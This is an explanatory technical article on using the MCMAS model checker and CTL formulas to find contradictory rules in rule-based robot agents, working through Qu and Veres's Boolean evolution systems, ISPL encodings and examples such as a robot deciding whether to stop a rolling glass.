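# Checking the rules of an autonomous agent for contradictions with MCMAS and similar model checkers

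## Rule-based agents and the ways their rules can conflict

An autonomous agent, such as a household robot, can make decisions using explicit rules of the form "if this holds, conclude or do that". Two such rules contradict each other when both apply in the same situation but require opposite things. For example, a robot might consider doing nothing about a glass that is rolling across a table. Under one of its rules, if the robot remains idle, it does not stop the object. Under another, if the object is going to end up useless, the robot stops it. The robot also uses some simple physics, by which an object that nobody stops falls off the table, breaks and becomes useless. If the robot remains idle, one rule therefore makes "stop the object" false and the other makes it true.

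Qu and Veres wrote these rules for a case study in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016). They added the rule about useless objects to show a different fault, reasoning that loops, but the rules as written also produce the clash. They find such faults by model checking, in which a program works through every situation the rules can lead to and reports whether any contains a contradiction. They built the method into MCMAS, an open-source model checker for systems of several agents.

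### Rules, guards and states

The robot's knowledge consists of Boolean variables, which are true or false. Six of them are enough for the glass, here with shortened names: *idle*, *rolling*, *stop*, *fall*, *break* and *useless*. A rule has a guard and an assignment. The guard is a condition, a Boolean formula over the variables, and when it is true the assignment sets one variable to true or to false. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the example comes to five rules:

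- idle rule: `idle → ¬stop`
- fall rule: `rolling ∧ ¬stop → fall`
- break rule: `fall → break`
- waste rule: `break → useless`
- rescue rule: `useless → stop`

A state is one assignment of values to all the variables. A rule is enabled in a state if its guard is true there. Some variables, such as predictions about the glass, begin with the value "unknown", and a rule does not fire while the truth of its guard is still unknown. In the scheme of Qu and Veres all enabled rules apply at the same moment, every variable that no rule touches keeps its value, and the result is the next state. Starting from an idle robot and a rolling glass, the five rules give this run:

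| State | idle | rolling | stop | fall | break | useless | Enabled rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | unknown | unknown | unknown | idle, fall |
| 1 | true | true | false | true | unknown | unknown | idle, fall, break |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true | unknown | idle, fall, break, waste |
| 3 | true | true | false | true | true | true | all five |

In state 3 the idle rule sets *stop* to false and the rescue rule sets it to true. This is a conflict, which occurs when two rules enabled in the same reachable state set one variable to opposite values. A state is reachable if the rules can lead to it from some permitted starting state. A rule set is consistent if it has no conflicts, though Qu and Veres also use a stricter sense that forbids a variable from changing its value back later.

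### Where the rules sit in the agent

Rules like these usually belong to a larger program. A common design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, which programmers write in languages such as Jason and 2APL. Its beliefs are what it currently holds true about the world. Its desires are the plans that currently apply, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Qu and Veres describe a version that repeats the same reasoning cycle a roughly fixed number of times per second.

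At the start of each cycle, the sensors deliver new facts (percepts), and the agent adds them to its beliefs or corrects old ones. The agent then applies its rules repeatedly until no variable changes. Some rules describe physics, such as what falls or breaks, and others state how the agent ought to behave. A plan consists of a trigger, a context and a list of actions. Once the rules have made the trigger true, the agent carries out the actions if the context matches its beliefs.

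To choose an action, the robot simulates a physical model some way into the future for each available action, turns the outcome into predicted events such as *fall*, and checks whether these events are consistent with its behaviour rules. It drops the actions that fail the check and picks among the rest by other means, such as a planner. Sensor input stays constant within a cycle, so any change during the cycle comes from the rules. This makes it reasonable to study the rules as a closed system.

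Uncertain perception makes the check much larger. In the case study, the robot may be seeing a glass on the table or only an effect of the light, which it would be a mistake to grab at. Where safety is at stake, Qu and Veres require that an action break no rule under any combination of truth values for the undecided perceptions. Ten undecided perceptions give 1,024 combinations for each available action, and the robot has to decide while the glass is rolling. Speed matters less when a programmer runs the same check at the design stage. In both uses, the method finds contradictions but does not resolve them. The programmer then rewrites a rule, or the robot consults another sensor or considers another action.

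### When two active rules contradict each other

Three questions about a pair of rules are easy to confuse, and a conflict needs a yes to all of them.

Two rules can conflict only if their guards can both be true at once, which depends only on the guards' formulas. The case study also contains the rule `rolling ∧ stop → ¬fall`, the counterpart of the fall rule. The two rules assign opposite values to *fall*, but one guard requires *stop* to be true and the other requires it to be false, so no state satisfies both, regardless of the other rules.

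The guards *idle* and *useless* do not exclude each other, but whether the robot can reach a state in which both are true depends on its other rules. If the programmer deletes the break rule from the set of five, nothing gives *break* a value, so *useless* stays unknown and the rescue rule never fires. A check of the guards alone would still report a conflict between the idle rule and the rescue rule, which would be a false alarm.

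Two rules that are enabled together conflict only if they require opposite things. In state 0 of the table, the idle rule and the fall rule are both enabled but don't conflict, because one sets *stop* and the other sets *fall*. Two enabled rules can also set the same variable without conflicting. For example, the case study has another rule, `¬useless → ¬stop`, which agrees with the idle rule whenever both are enabled.

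Reachability is the only one of the three questions that is hard to answer, because it depends on every rule in the set and on the permitted starting states, while the other two depend only on the two rules being compared. Someone has to choose the starting states, and a poor choice can hide a conflict. Qu and Veres illustrate this with Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm and require it to obey orders that cause no harm. In their example, a man orders the robot to kill someone and threatens to kill himself if it refuses, so a human comes to harm whether or not the robot obeys. A designer who did not think of such a threat, and left it out of the starting states, would find no conflict in the same laws.

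### Model checking

Running the rules from every starting state would settle reachability, but the number of runs doubles with each variable that may start as true or false. Three such variables require eight runs, and forty require about a trillion. Qu and Veres make this objection to an older alternative, the query language 4QL, whose variables can also be "unknown" or "inconsistent". Its algorithm could check consistency, but only for one starting assignment at a time.

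A model checker treats all the runs together. Its input is a finite model and a formula that expresses the property to be checked. The model consists of a set of states, the starting states among them, and the possible steps between states. The checker begins with the starting states, adds every state one step further on, and repeats this until no new state appears. The procedure must end because the model is finite. The checker then reports whether the formula is true in the model. If it is false, the checker can, for many kinds of formula, also supply a counterexample, which is a run (or a tree of runs) that shows how the formula fails. The four rows of the table are a counterexample to the claim that the idle robot never gets into a conflict. For a formula expressing that something *can* happen, a run in which it happens is called a witness.

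When a model checker returns "true", the property holds in every run of the model, not only in the cases somebody thought to test. The result applies only to the model, so if the model's physics rules are wrong about glasses, the result is wrong about them too.

Often only a tiny fraction of a model's possible states are reachable. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2009), in *MCMAS*, measured this on the "dining cryptographers", a protocol that lets a group at a restaurant find out whether one of them paid the bill without learning who. With ten cryptographers, the model has 1.86 × 10¹¹ possible states, and 33,792 of them are reachable, about one in 5.5 million. With eighteen, it has 8 × 10¹⁹ possible states and 15 million reachable ones. A conflict in a possible state is therefore weak evidence that the agent will ever encounter it.

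The formulas are written in Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which expresses what holds along the paths leading out of a state. A path is one continuing run of the model. A state with several possible successors has several paths leading out of it, and CTL distinguishes between "on all paths" (A) and "on some path" (E). Four of its operators are enough to check rules. The examples in the last column are all true in state 0 of the glass run.

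| Operator | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | on every path, p holds now and in every later state | `AG rolling`, since no rule changes this variable |
| EF p | on some path, p holds now or in some later state | `EF (idle ∧ useless)` |
| AF p | on every path, p holds sooner or later | `AF break` |
| EX p | in at least one possible next state, p holds | `EX fall` |

A formula is true in the model only if it is true in every starting state. The claim that the idle rule and the rescue rule never apply in the same state is written `¬EF (idle ∧ useless)`, or equivalently `AG ¬(idle ∧ useless)`, and the run in the table is a counterexample to it.

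### Storing very many states at once

A list of all reachable states would soon become too large for memory, so MCMAS stores a set of states as one formula. For example, `idle ∧ useless` stands for all the states in which both variables are true, regardless of the other variables. MCMAS represents the formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph that gives the formula's value for any values of its variables.

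Take the formula (a ∧ b) ∨ c, where ∨ means "or". Its truth table has eight rows, and a full decision tree, which tests *a*, then *b*, then *c* on every branch, has seven test points and eight endpoints. If *a* is false, *b* does not matter and the result depends only on *c*. The result also depends only on *c* if *a* is true and *b* is false, so these branches can share one test of *c*. If *a* and *b* are both true, the formula is true whatever *c* is. Merging the repeated parts leaves three test points and two endpoints, "true" and "false".

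The model checker works directly on these graphs, finding the states that two sets share by combining their graphs with "and", without listing individual states. How much this saves depends on the order of the variables. With the order *a*, *c*, *b*, the same small formula needs four test points, and in large models a bad order can make the graph orders of magnitude bigger. For some formulas no order gives a small graph, so good compression is not guaranteed and is known only from experience with particular models.

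### From expert systems to robots

Researchers checked rules for contradictions before they applied such checks to robots. In the 1980s, developers wrote large rule bases for expert systems, which are programs that give advice in a specialist's field. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*. ONCOCIN's rules followed a fixed format, so a program could detect common errors automatically. They said that two rules conflict if they succeed in the same situation with conflicting results, and that one of them is redundant if the results are the same. In a later book chapter, *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, they distinguished whether the rules are correct from whether the program applies them correctly, and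 limited the checker to the rules.

Nguyen and colleagues at Lockheed went further with a program called CHECK, described in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985). It looked for conflicting, redundant, missing and circular rules, and charted which rules depended on which. Their 1987 article, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, added unnecessary conditions to the problems it checked for. Rules flagged by such a checker needed a closer look, since an odd pair may be intentional or harmless. These early programs worked mainly by comparing the conditions and conclusions of rules. Such a comparison can show that *idle* and *useless* do not exclude each other, but not whether the robot's other rules ever make both true at once.

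MCMAS came from a different line of research, on systems in which several agents act and hold knowledge about one another. Its first version appeared in 2003, and *MCMAS* (Lomuscio and Raimondi, 2006) presented the first documented release. Lomuscio and colleagues completely rebuilt the tool for the 2009 version, which was by their account several orders of magnitude faster than the original prototype and added counterexamples, witnesses and a graphical interface. Besides CTL, it accepts formulas about what an agent knows and what a group of agents can bring about. Hongyang Qu, one of its developers, later worked on robot rules with Sandor Veres at the University of Sheffield. They published preliminary results at the European Control Conference in 2014 and the full article, with a new way to extract counterexamples, in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* in 2016.

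The latest public release of MCMAS is version 1.3.0, which SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, distributes for Linux, Mac and Windows. In July 2026, SAIL's *Software* still listed MCMAS among the programs the group was "actively maintaining", but other signs suggest a slow pace. The user manual on the group's site, SAIL's *MCMAS v1.2.2*, describes a release from March 2015, and the graphical interface requires Java 7, which dates from 2011. The command-line program needs neither Java nor the interface. It reads a text file containing the model and the formulas, and prints whether each formula is true.

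## Writing a rule set as a program for MCMAS

To check a rule set with MCMAS, a programmer has to write it as a finite model in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language), the tool's input language. Qu and Veres first define a small mathematical model, called a Boolean evolution system, and specify what counts as an inconsistency in it. They then translate the system into ISPL almost line by line. Choices in both steps can change the verdict, and the rules have a different meaning under the default setting of MCMAS from the one Qu and Veres define.

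### Boolean evolution systems

A Boolean evolution system is a pair ⟨B, R⟩, where B is a set of Boolean variables and R is a set of rules over them, written like the rules for the rolling glass. Rules with the same guard *g* can share a line, so `g → b ∧ c` stands for the two rules `g → b` and `g → c`. The right-hand side is therefore a list of assignments, and the notation cannot express a rule that leaves a choice open, such as "if g, then b or c".

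Known variables start as true or false, while unknown variables start with the value "unknown". For a robot, Qu and Veres treat the facts it has sensed with certainty and the actions it is considering as known variables. They treat uncertain perceptions and predicted events, such as the fall of the glass, as unknown variables. A rule can change an unknown variable to true or false, but no rule can change a variable back to unknown.

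In symbols, with s for the present state and s′ for the next one, the update of a variable *b* is:

- s′(b) = true if some enabled rule has the form `g → b`
- s′(b) = false if some enabled rule has the form `g → ¬b`
- s′(b) = s(b) otherwise

All guards refer to the old state s, so the effect of one rule can enable another only in the next step. Suppose a robot carries a tray with both hands and has the rules `left → ¬right` and `right → ¬left`, which are meant to free one hand. Both guards are true in the first state, so both hands let go at once.

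The definition gives a variable two values when its first two cases both apply to it. This is a conflict, and Qu and Veres handle it when they build the model, by letting the run branch. They also assume that at least one rule is enabled in every state. Their first example breaks this assumption, but this is harmless because the third case leaves every value unchanged when no rule applies.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

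Qu and Veres call a system inconsistent if any of three things happens during a run:

1. Two enabled rules give the same variable opposite values at the same moment.
2. A rule changes a known variable to the opposite of its starting value.
3. A rule reverses an unknown variable after an earlier rule has settled it as true or false.

The first condition is the conflict between two rules. The other two concern a single variable over time, and a single rule can cause them. Qu and Veres justify these two conditions on the grounds that sensor input stays constant within a reasoning cycle, so if a variable changes from true to false, the rules have overturned something the robot observed, decided or already concluded from the same input.

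They consider this too strict for some systems. A known variable's starting value may not come directly from the environment, and it may be wrong, in which case a rule that reverses it corrects it. They therefore also use a relaxed version, which ignores reversals as long as the system eventually reaches a state that the rules no longer change. Only the first condition then counts as an inconsistency.

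The rolling glass example shows the difference between the strict and relaxed versions if the programmer deletes the idle rule and keeps the other four. The run goes as before until the rescue rule, now unopposed, changes *stop* from false to true. The strict version treats this as an inconsistency because *stop* already had a known value. The relaxed version allows the change. One sensible reading is that the robot worked out what would happen if it did nothing, and changed its decision.

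The relaxed version also has a drawback here. In the final state *stop* is true, but so are *fall*, *break* and *useless*, because none of the four rules withdraws a prediction. A program that took its forecasts from this state would predict that the robot stops the glass and that the glass breaks anyway. The strict check would have flagged the run for the programmer. Which version is appropriate depends on whether the rules are supposed to revise earlier values, which only the people who wrote them can settle.

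### A conflict that appears in the second step

The first example in Qu and Veres has two lines, `a → ¬b ∧ c` and `¬b → ¬c`. Written out separately, they are three rules:

- rule 1: `a → ¬b`
- rule 2: `a → c`
- rule 3: `¬b → ¬c`

Here *a* is known, and *b* and *c* are unknown. If *a* starts as true, the run goes like this:

| Step | a | b | c | Enabled rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | unknown | unknown | 1 and 2 | *b* becomes false, *c* becomes true |
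| 2 | true | false | true | 1, 2 and 3 | rule 2 sets *c* to true, rule 3 sets *c* to false |

Rule 3 is not enabled at first because *b*, and therefore ¬*b*, is still unknown. It becomes enabled only after rule 1 makes *b* false, and then it contradicts rule 2. A programmer who looked only at the starting state would see two rules that set different variables and do not conflict.

In the model, the state at step 2 has two successors. One is the same state, with *c* still true, and in the other *c* is false. All three rules are enabled in that second state too, so the same conflict arises again and the run can alternate between the two states indefinitely. If *a* starts as false, no guard is true and nothing ever changes. The model therefore has four reachable states: the two starting states and the two that differ in the value of *c*.

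Another way to check the rules is to treat them as plain implications and ask whether any assignment of truth values satisfies them all. Qu and Veres mention this test for a given set of starting values. It gives the same answer for this example, since the formulas have solutions with *a* false and none with *a* true. The two approaches give different answers for the glass without the idle rule. No assignment with *rolling* true and *stop* false satisfies the four implications, but the relaxed version finds no problem with a run that starts there. This is because a rule in a Boolean evolution system is an instruction for changing a state, and the state before the change does not have to satisfy it.

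### The program in ISPL

ISPL describes systems of agents. Each agent has variables, a list of actions, a protocol that determines which actions it may take in each state, and an evolution function that determines how its variables change. A rule set on its own needs only the variables and the evolution function, so Qu and Veres use a single agent with a single action that is always available. The actions and protocols become useful once other agents can influence the outcome.

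The following file contains their example, arranged according to the grammar in the MCMAS manual from SAIL:

```
Semantics = SingleAssignment;

Agent Robot
  Vars:
    a : boolean;
    b : {Unknown, True, False};
    c : {Unknown, True, False};
  end Vars
  Actions = {none};
  Protocol:
    Other : {none};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    b=False if a=true;
    c=True if a=true;
    c=False if b=False;
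  end Evolution
end Agent

Evaluation
  c_true if Robot.c=True;
  c_false if Robot.c=False;
end Evaluation

InitStates
  Robot.b=Unknown and Robot.c=Unknown;
end InitStates

Formulae
  AG (!c_false);
end Formulae
```

**Vars** declares the variables. A known variable has the type `boolean`. ISPL has no built-in value for "unknown", so an unknown variable gets an enumerated type, whose permitted values the programmer names. These values begin with capitals because the lower-case words `true` and `false` are reserved for Booleans. Several single capital letters, among them A, E, F, G, K and X, cannot be used as names because they are operators in formulas.

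**Evolution** contains the rules, with the assignment first and the guard after `if`. The version printed in Qu and Veres has a mistake in its third line, `b=False if c=False`, which reverses the rule `¬b → ¬c`. With that line, no rule ever sets *c* to false, and the conflict the example is meant to show disappears. The program is still valid ISPL, so a syntax check would not catch the error. Generating the ISPL code from the rules with a compiler, which Qu and Veres remark would be easy, would help prevent such mistakes.

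The guard ¬b has to be written as `b=False`, because `!(b=True)` is also true when *b* is unknown. With `!(b=True)`, rule 3 would be enabled from the start and would clash with rule 2 in the first step, before anything had made *b* false. For a longer guard, the programmer has to move the negation inward to the individual variables, so that ¬(b ∧ c) becomes `b=False or c=False`.

**InitStates** defines the permitted starting states with a condition. The condition in the file does not restrict *a*, so MCMAS starts from both of its values. Adding `Robot.a=true` would leave only one starting state. A condition can also exclude nonsensical combinations of values. In the glass example, a robot that starts both idle and stopping the glass would violate the strict version in its first step, because the idle rule would reverse *stop*. The condition `!(Robot.idle=true and Robot.stop=true)` excludes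 this starting state.

**Evaluation** names the facts that formulas can use, since an ISPL formula cannot refer to a variable directly. Qu and Veres define two names for each known variable, one for true and one for false, and three for each unknown variable. Their example has eight names, but the formula in this file needs only one. True and false need separate names because `!c_true` holds both when *c* is false and when it is unknown.

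The formula holds if *c* never becomes false. It fails for the rules as Qu and Veres intended them, because *c* becomes false in the run that starts with *a* true, but it would hold for the rules as they printed them. This formula only tests the translation. A general search for conflicts has to cover every pair of rules that set the same variable to opposite values.

Qu and Veres point out that the rules could also be written in the input language of NuSMV, another symbolic model checker, because the rules don't use ISPL's actions and protocols.

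### Unknown does not mean "either"

An unknown variable is one that no rule has settled yet. It is easy to mistake it for one that might be true or false, and doing so can hide a conflict.

The robot that cannot tell a glass from an effect of the light has the rules `idle → ¬stop` and `glass → stop`. It is idle, and the programmer has declared *glass* as unknown. No rule gives *glass* a value, so the second rule is never enabled and the checker finds no conflict. But if the object is a glass, the two rules contradict each other.

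Qu and Veres require a safety check over every combination of undecided perceptions. For this check, *glass* must be an ordinary Boolean variable with no condition in InitStates, so that MCMAS starts from both values. Their text is confusing on this point because they assign uncertain perceptions to the unknown variables and then say that the starting states cover every possible value of those variables. By their definition, every unknown variable starts as "unknown", and only the known variables take all their values. The remark makes sense if "unknown" is a slip for "known".

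The programmer therefore has to decide what the uncertainty means for each uncertain fact. A prediction such as *fall*, which the rules are supposed to derive, should start as unknown. A perception that the rules cannot determine, but that is definitely true or false in the world, should have both true and false as possible initial values.

### How large the model becomes

A model with n₁ unknown and n₂ known variables has 3^n₁ × 2^n₂ possible states, because each unknown variable has three possible values and each known variable has two. If InitStates doesn't constrain the known variables, there are 2^n₂ starting states.

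| Rule set | Unknown variables | Known variables | Possible states | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Rolling glass | 3 | 3 | 216 | 8 |
| Twenty variables of each kind | 20 | 20 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 million |

Changing an undecided perception from an unknown variable to a known one reduces the number of possible states by a third and doubles the number of starting states. The variable also takes slightly less space to store. MCMAS encodes states in binary for its decision diagrams, and Qu and Veres count one binary variable for a known variable and two for an unknown one. An unknown variable therefore leaves one of the four binary combinations unused.

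If k variables receive opposite values in the same state, the conflict gives that state 2^k successors in the model, one for each combination of outcomes. Ten such variables would give 1,024. Qu and Veres describe the outcome as a random choice, but the software on an actual robot might do something different, such as keeping whichever value it wrote last. States that follow a conflict may therefore exist only because of an arbitrary choice in the model, so it is sensible to repair the earliest conflict before worrying about later ones.

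In this kind of model, the agent has only one action and every rule has a definite effect, so a run can branch only where two enabled rules disagree. Any state with two different successors therefore reveals a conflict, provided that MCMAS applies all the enabled rules together.

### One line at a time, or all together

By default it does not. SAIL's manual for version 1.2.2 describes two settings for the evolution function. The programmer selects one with a `Semantics` line at the top of the file, and MCMAS uses MultiAssignment if the line is missing.

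Under MultiAssignment, a line may assign values to several variables, but MCMAS executes only one line per agent in each step and leaves the agent's other variables unchanged. If several lines are enabled, the model contains a successor for each choice. Under SingleAssignment, each line may assign a value to only one variable. MCMAS groups the lines by the variable they set, and lines from different groups take effect in the same step. The names are rather misleading here, since only SingleAssignment lets several of an agent's lines take effect at once.

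SAIL illustrates the difference with two agents whose variables count round in circles. The environment has a variable *a* that goes 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. The second agent, TestAgent, has its own *a* with the same cycle, a variable *b* that goes 2, 3, 4 and back to 2, and a variable *c* that alternates between 2 and 3. From the same state, the two settings give these successors:

| | Environment a | TestAgent a | TestAgent b | TestAgent c |
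|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| MultiAssignment, first successor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MultiAssignment, second successor | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| MultiAssignment, third successor | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SingleAssignment, only successor | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The formula in the example is true if the environment's *a* can ever equal TestAgent's *b*. For the same model, it is true under MultiAssignment and false under SingleAssignment. Under MultiAssignment, *b* can stay at 3 while *a* moves from 2 to 3, so the two can be equal in one step. Under SingleAssignment, both variables change in every step. They go from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4, then to 1 and 2, and then back to 2 and 3, so they are never equal.

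SingleAssignment suits a Boolean evolution system because all enabled rules apply at the same moment. Qu and Veres appear to have used this setting, though their printed excerpts contain no `Semantics` line to confirm it. Each of their evolution lines sets one variable, as SingleAssignment requires, and their diagram of the first example shows the four states that simultaneous updating produces. However, they describe the left-hand side of an evolution line as a set of assignments, which fits MultiAssignment better. They may have left the `Semantics` line out of the excerpts, but a reader who copies the excerpts into a file as printed will get MultiAssignment.

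The mistake can go unnoticed because some results stay the same. For the rolling glass, with the robot initially idle, both settings give the same five reachable states, and the conflict over *stop* appears under both. But the claim `AF break`, that the glass eventually breaks on every path, is true only under SingleAssignment. Under MultiAssignment, the model contains a run in which MCMAS picks the idle rule in every step. That rule sets *stop* to false, but *stop* is already false, so nothing changes and the glass never falls.

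The wrong setting can also produce a false report of a contradiction. For example, a vehicle might have the rules `alarm → brake`, `alarm → ¬drive`, `brake ∧ drive → fault` and `alarm → ¬fault`, and start with the alarm on, the motor driving and the brake off. If all the rules apply together, the brake goes on as the motor stops, so *brake* and *drive* are never true in the same state. If only one line takes effect per step, the brake may go on before the motor stops. The third and fourth rules are then both enabled and require opposite values of *fault*, although the vehicle would never reach this state if the rules were applied as intended.

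Conversely, the default setting can hide a real conflict. The robot with the tray lets go with both hands when its two rules apply together. If the rules take effect one at a time, one hand lets go, the rule that depended on its grip is no longer enabled, and the other hand keeps holding the tray. If two further rules contradicted each other only when neither hand was holding the tray, the model would never reach that state under the default setting, and MCMAS would report no conflicts. A robot with little processing power can be deliberately designed to apply one rule at a time, but then its software has to work in the same way as the model.

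SAIL's manual does not specify what happens under SingleAssignment when two enabled lines set the same variable. Since they belong to the same group, the natural reading is that either may take effect, which gives the two successors that Qu and Veres require. Running the small program above can test this, because MCMAS prints the number of reachable states after each run. Four states would match the intended model. Six would mean that the lines take effect one at a time, since the run would also pass through a state in which only *b* has a value and another in which only *c* does. Three would mean that the state with *c* false is missing and MCMAS has not branched at the conflict. The option `-exportmodel` writes all the states and steps to a file, so the programmer can compare them with the run worked out by hand.

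## Searching for a state in which two rules contradict each other

Once the ISPL model behaves as the rules are supposed to, the programmer can search it for conflicts. Qu and Veres give two ways to do this. The successor test checks for a state from which the same variable can become either true or false in the next step. The guard test checks for a state in which two rules with opposite assignments are both enabled. If the translation into ISPL is correct, the two tests give the same result, but the guard test is faster and less sensitive to mistakes in the model.

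### The successor test

In a model like this, a run branches only where two enabled rules disagree over a variable. For a variable *b*, CTL can express such a branching with EX ("in at least one possible next state"):

`AG ¬(EX b_true ∧ EX b_false)`

The formula is true if no reachable state has one successor with *b* true and another with *b* false. A full check needs this condition for every variable, so Qu and Veres join the conditions with "and" under a single AG. They leave out the value "unknown" because no rule can set a variable to it.

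The rules `a → ¬b`, `a → c` and `¬b → ¬c` from the previous section satisfy the condition for *b*, since only one rule sets *b*, but fail the condition for *c* because of the clash in the second step.

The successor test compares two possible futures of the same state, so no formula of Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), the other common language for model checking, can express it. LTL describes one run at a time, and on a single run *b* has only one value in the next state.

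The stricter sense of consistency also forbids a rule from reversing a value that is already settled. A reversal happens within one step of one run, so the formula needs only one EX: `AG ¬(b_true ∧ EX b_false)`. A second formula, with true and false exchanged, covers the opposite reversal. For the rolling glass without the idle rule, this second formula fails for *stop*, because the rescue rule changes *stop* from false to true. A change from unknown to true violates neither formula, because neither `b_true` nor `b_false` holds while *b* is unknown.

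### The guard test

The guard test starts from the rules. For each pair of rules that set the same variable to opposite values, the programmer or a program checks whether the guards g₁ and g₂ can be true together. If they can, a new proposition C stands for the states that satisfy `g₁ ∧ g₂`. With C₁ to Cₘ for all the pairs that pass this first check, the formula is:

`¬EF (C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₘ)`

The formula contains no EX. Whether a state satisfies C₁ depends only on the values in that state, so the checker does not have to compare the state's successors. This makes the search a plain reachability problem. The checker has a fixed set of bad states and has to find out whether the rules can lead to any of them.

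The usual algorithm for EF works backwards. It starts with the bad states, adds every state that can reach one of them in a single step, and repeats this until it finds no new states. Qu and Veres point out that a model checker can skip this search, because it builds the set of reachable states anyway. In the sample runs in SAIL's manual, MCMAS prints "Building reachable state space" before "Checking formulae". There is a conflict exactly if the set of reachable states contains a bad state.

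The checker can also look for bad states while it generates the reachable ones, and stop at the first it finds. This makes detecting an early conflict very fast. A consistent rule set takes longer, because the checker has to generate every reachable state before it can report that there is no conflict.

The guard test also has an LTL version, so a programmer could run it in a checker that accepts only LTL, such as SPIN. But Qu and Veres warn that SPIN has to go through the starting states one by one, a drawback they also see in 4QL.

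### One decision diagram per variable

The number of pairs can grow quickly. If twenty rules set a variable to true and thirty set it to false, there are 600 pairs to consider. When Qu and Veres added the test to MCMAS, they avoided listing the pairs. For each variable, their program collects the guards g₁ to gⱼ of the rules that set it to true and the guards g₁′ to gₖ′ of the rules that set it to false. It then builds one binary decision diagram (BDD) for this formula:

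`D = (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gⱼ) ∧ (g₁′ ∨ … ∨ gₖ′)`

A state satisfies D if it enables at least one rule that sets the variable to true and at least one that sets it to false. The 600 separate propositions would together cover the same states, but the formula for D contains each of the fifty guards only once.

If D is false in every possible state, its BDD is empty and no two opposing rules for that variable can be enabled together, so the variable needs no further check. Otherwise the program intersects D with the set of reachable states, and any state in the intersection contains a conflict.

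For the five rules about the rolling glass, only *stop* needs a search. The rescue rule sets it to true and the idle rule sets it to false, so D is `useless ∧ idle`. No rule sets *fall*, *break* or *useless* to false, so their BDDs are empty. State 3 of the run is in D for *stop*, so the rescue and idle rules contradict each other there.

D shows which variable has contradictory rules, but not which of those rules contradict each other. This does not matter when there is one rule on each side, but when there are twenty on one side and thirty on the other, the programmer still has to use the counterexample to find the pair.

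SAIL's manual for version 1.2.2 lists command-line options for finding deadlocks and arithmetic overflows, but none for finding conflicting rules. A user of that release can still check for such conflicts by writing the test as an ordinary formula.

### Guards that overlap without a conflict

Consider a delivery robot with four variables. The floor is dry (*p*), the robot may hurry (*q*), it has to be careful (*r*), and it drives fast (*x*). The robot senses *p*, so *p* is a known variable, and the other three start as unknown. It has four rules:

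- `p → q`
- `¬p → r`
- `q → x`
- `r → ¬x`

Only *x* has rules on both sides, so the guard test checks only one formula, `q ∧ r`. The model has 2 × 3³ = 54 possible states, and *q* and *r* are both true in six of them, since *p* can then take either of its two values and *x* any of its three. A checker that only compared guards would therefore report a conflict between the last two rules.

The actual runs are short:

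| Floor | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* true | *q*, *r*, *x* unknown | *q* true | *q* true, *x* true |
| *p* false | *q*, *r*, *x* unknown | *r* true | *r* true, *x* false |

Nothing changes after two steps. Only six of the 54 possible states are reachable, and none of them has both *q* and *r* true, so the rule set is consistent. Each run can derive only one of the two because no rule changes *p*.

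Now suppose the robot sometimes carries a tray. The programmer adds a known variable *t* for the tray and the rule `t → r`, so that the robot is careful when it carries one. The model now has 108 possible states and four starting states:

| *p* (dry floor) | *t* (tray) | What the rules derive | Reachable states | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | *q*, then *x* true | 3 | no |
| false | false | *r*, then *x* false | 3 | no |
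| false | true | *r* (by two rules), then *x* false | 3 | no |
| true | true | *q* and *r*, then *x* both true and false | 4 | yes |

On a dry floor with a tray, the first step makes both *q* and *r* true. In that state, one rule requires the robot to drive fast and another forbids it. The two rules still conflict whichever value *x* then takes, so three of the thirteen reachable states contain the conflict. The new rule, which does not involve *x*, causes a conflict between two older rules that did not conflict before, so a programmer has to repeat the check after every change to the rule set.

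In ISPL, the two tests for *x* look like this:

```
Evaluation
  x_true if Robot.x=True;
  x_false if Robot.x=False;
  clash_x if Robot.q=True and Robot.r=True;
end Evaluation

Formulae
  AG (!((EX x_true) and (EX x_false)));
  !(EF clash_x);
end Formulae
```

Both formulas are true for the original four rules and false once the programmer has added the fifth. The negation in the second formula matters because MCMAS counts a formula as true only if it is true in every starting state. Three of the four starting states here never lead to the clash, so `EF clash_x`, which means that the clash can happen, is also false even though the conflict is real. A reader could easily take that result to mean that the rules never clash.

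A conflict like this is also easy to miss in testing. This one depends on two particular starting values. If it depended on ten, only one starting state in 1,024 would lead to it, and a tester picking starting states at random would probably need hundreds of attempts to find it.

### False alarms from impossible starting states

Suppose that *t* stands for a puddle on the floor instead of a tray. The rules are the same, so both tests again report a conflict when *p* and *t* are true. But a floor can't be dry and have a puddle on it, so the programmer can rule out this starting state by adding `!(Robot.p=true and Robot.t=true)` to the InitStates section. Nine reachable states remain, and none contains a conflict.

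The household robot in Qu and Veres has a similar problem. When it considers stopping the rolling object, its rules contradict each other if two variables start as true: *roll*, which means that the object is rolling across the table, and *virt_real*, which means that the robot has sensed an object where there is none. Stopping the object counts as handling it, and handling an object that does not exist counts as a sensing error, which contradicts the robot's goal of sensing correctly. In the real world, *roll* and *virt_real* cannot both be true, so a programmer might dismiss the contradiction as a false alarm.

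Qu and Veres keep this state and treat the clash as a sign that the robot has not yet determined what it sees and should consult more sensors. They add the rule `¬sensed_roll → ¬roll`, which makes the robot drop the belief that something is rolling if the extra sensors do not detect it, and a matching rule for *virt_real*. The robot can then choose correctly unless the extra sensors also support both beliefs.

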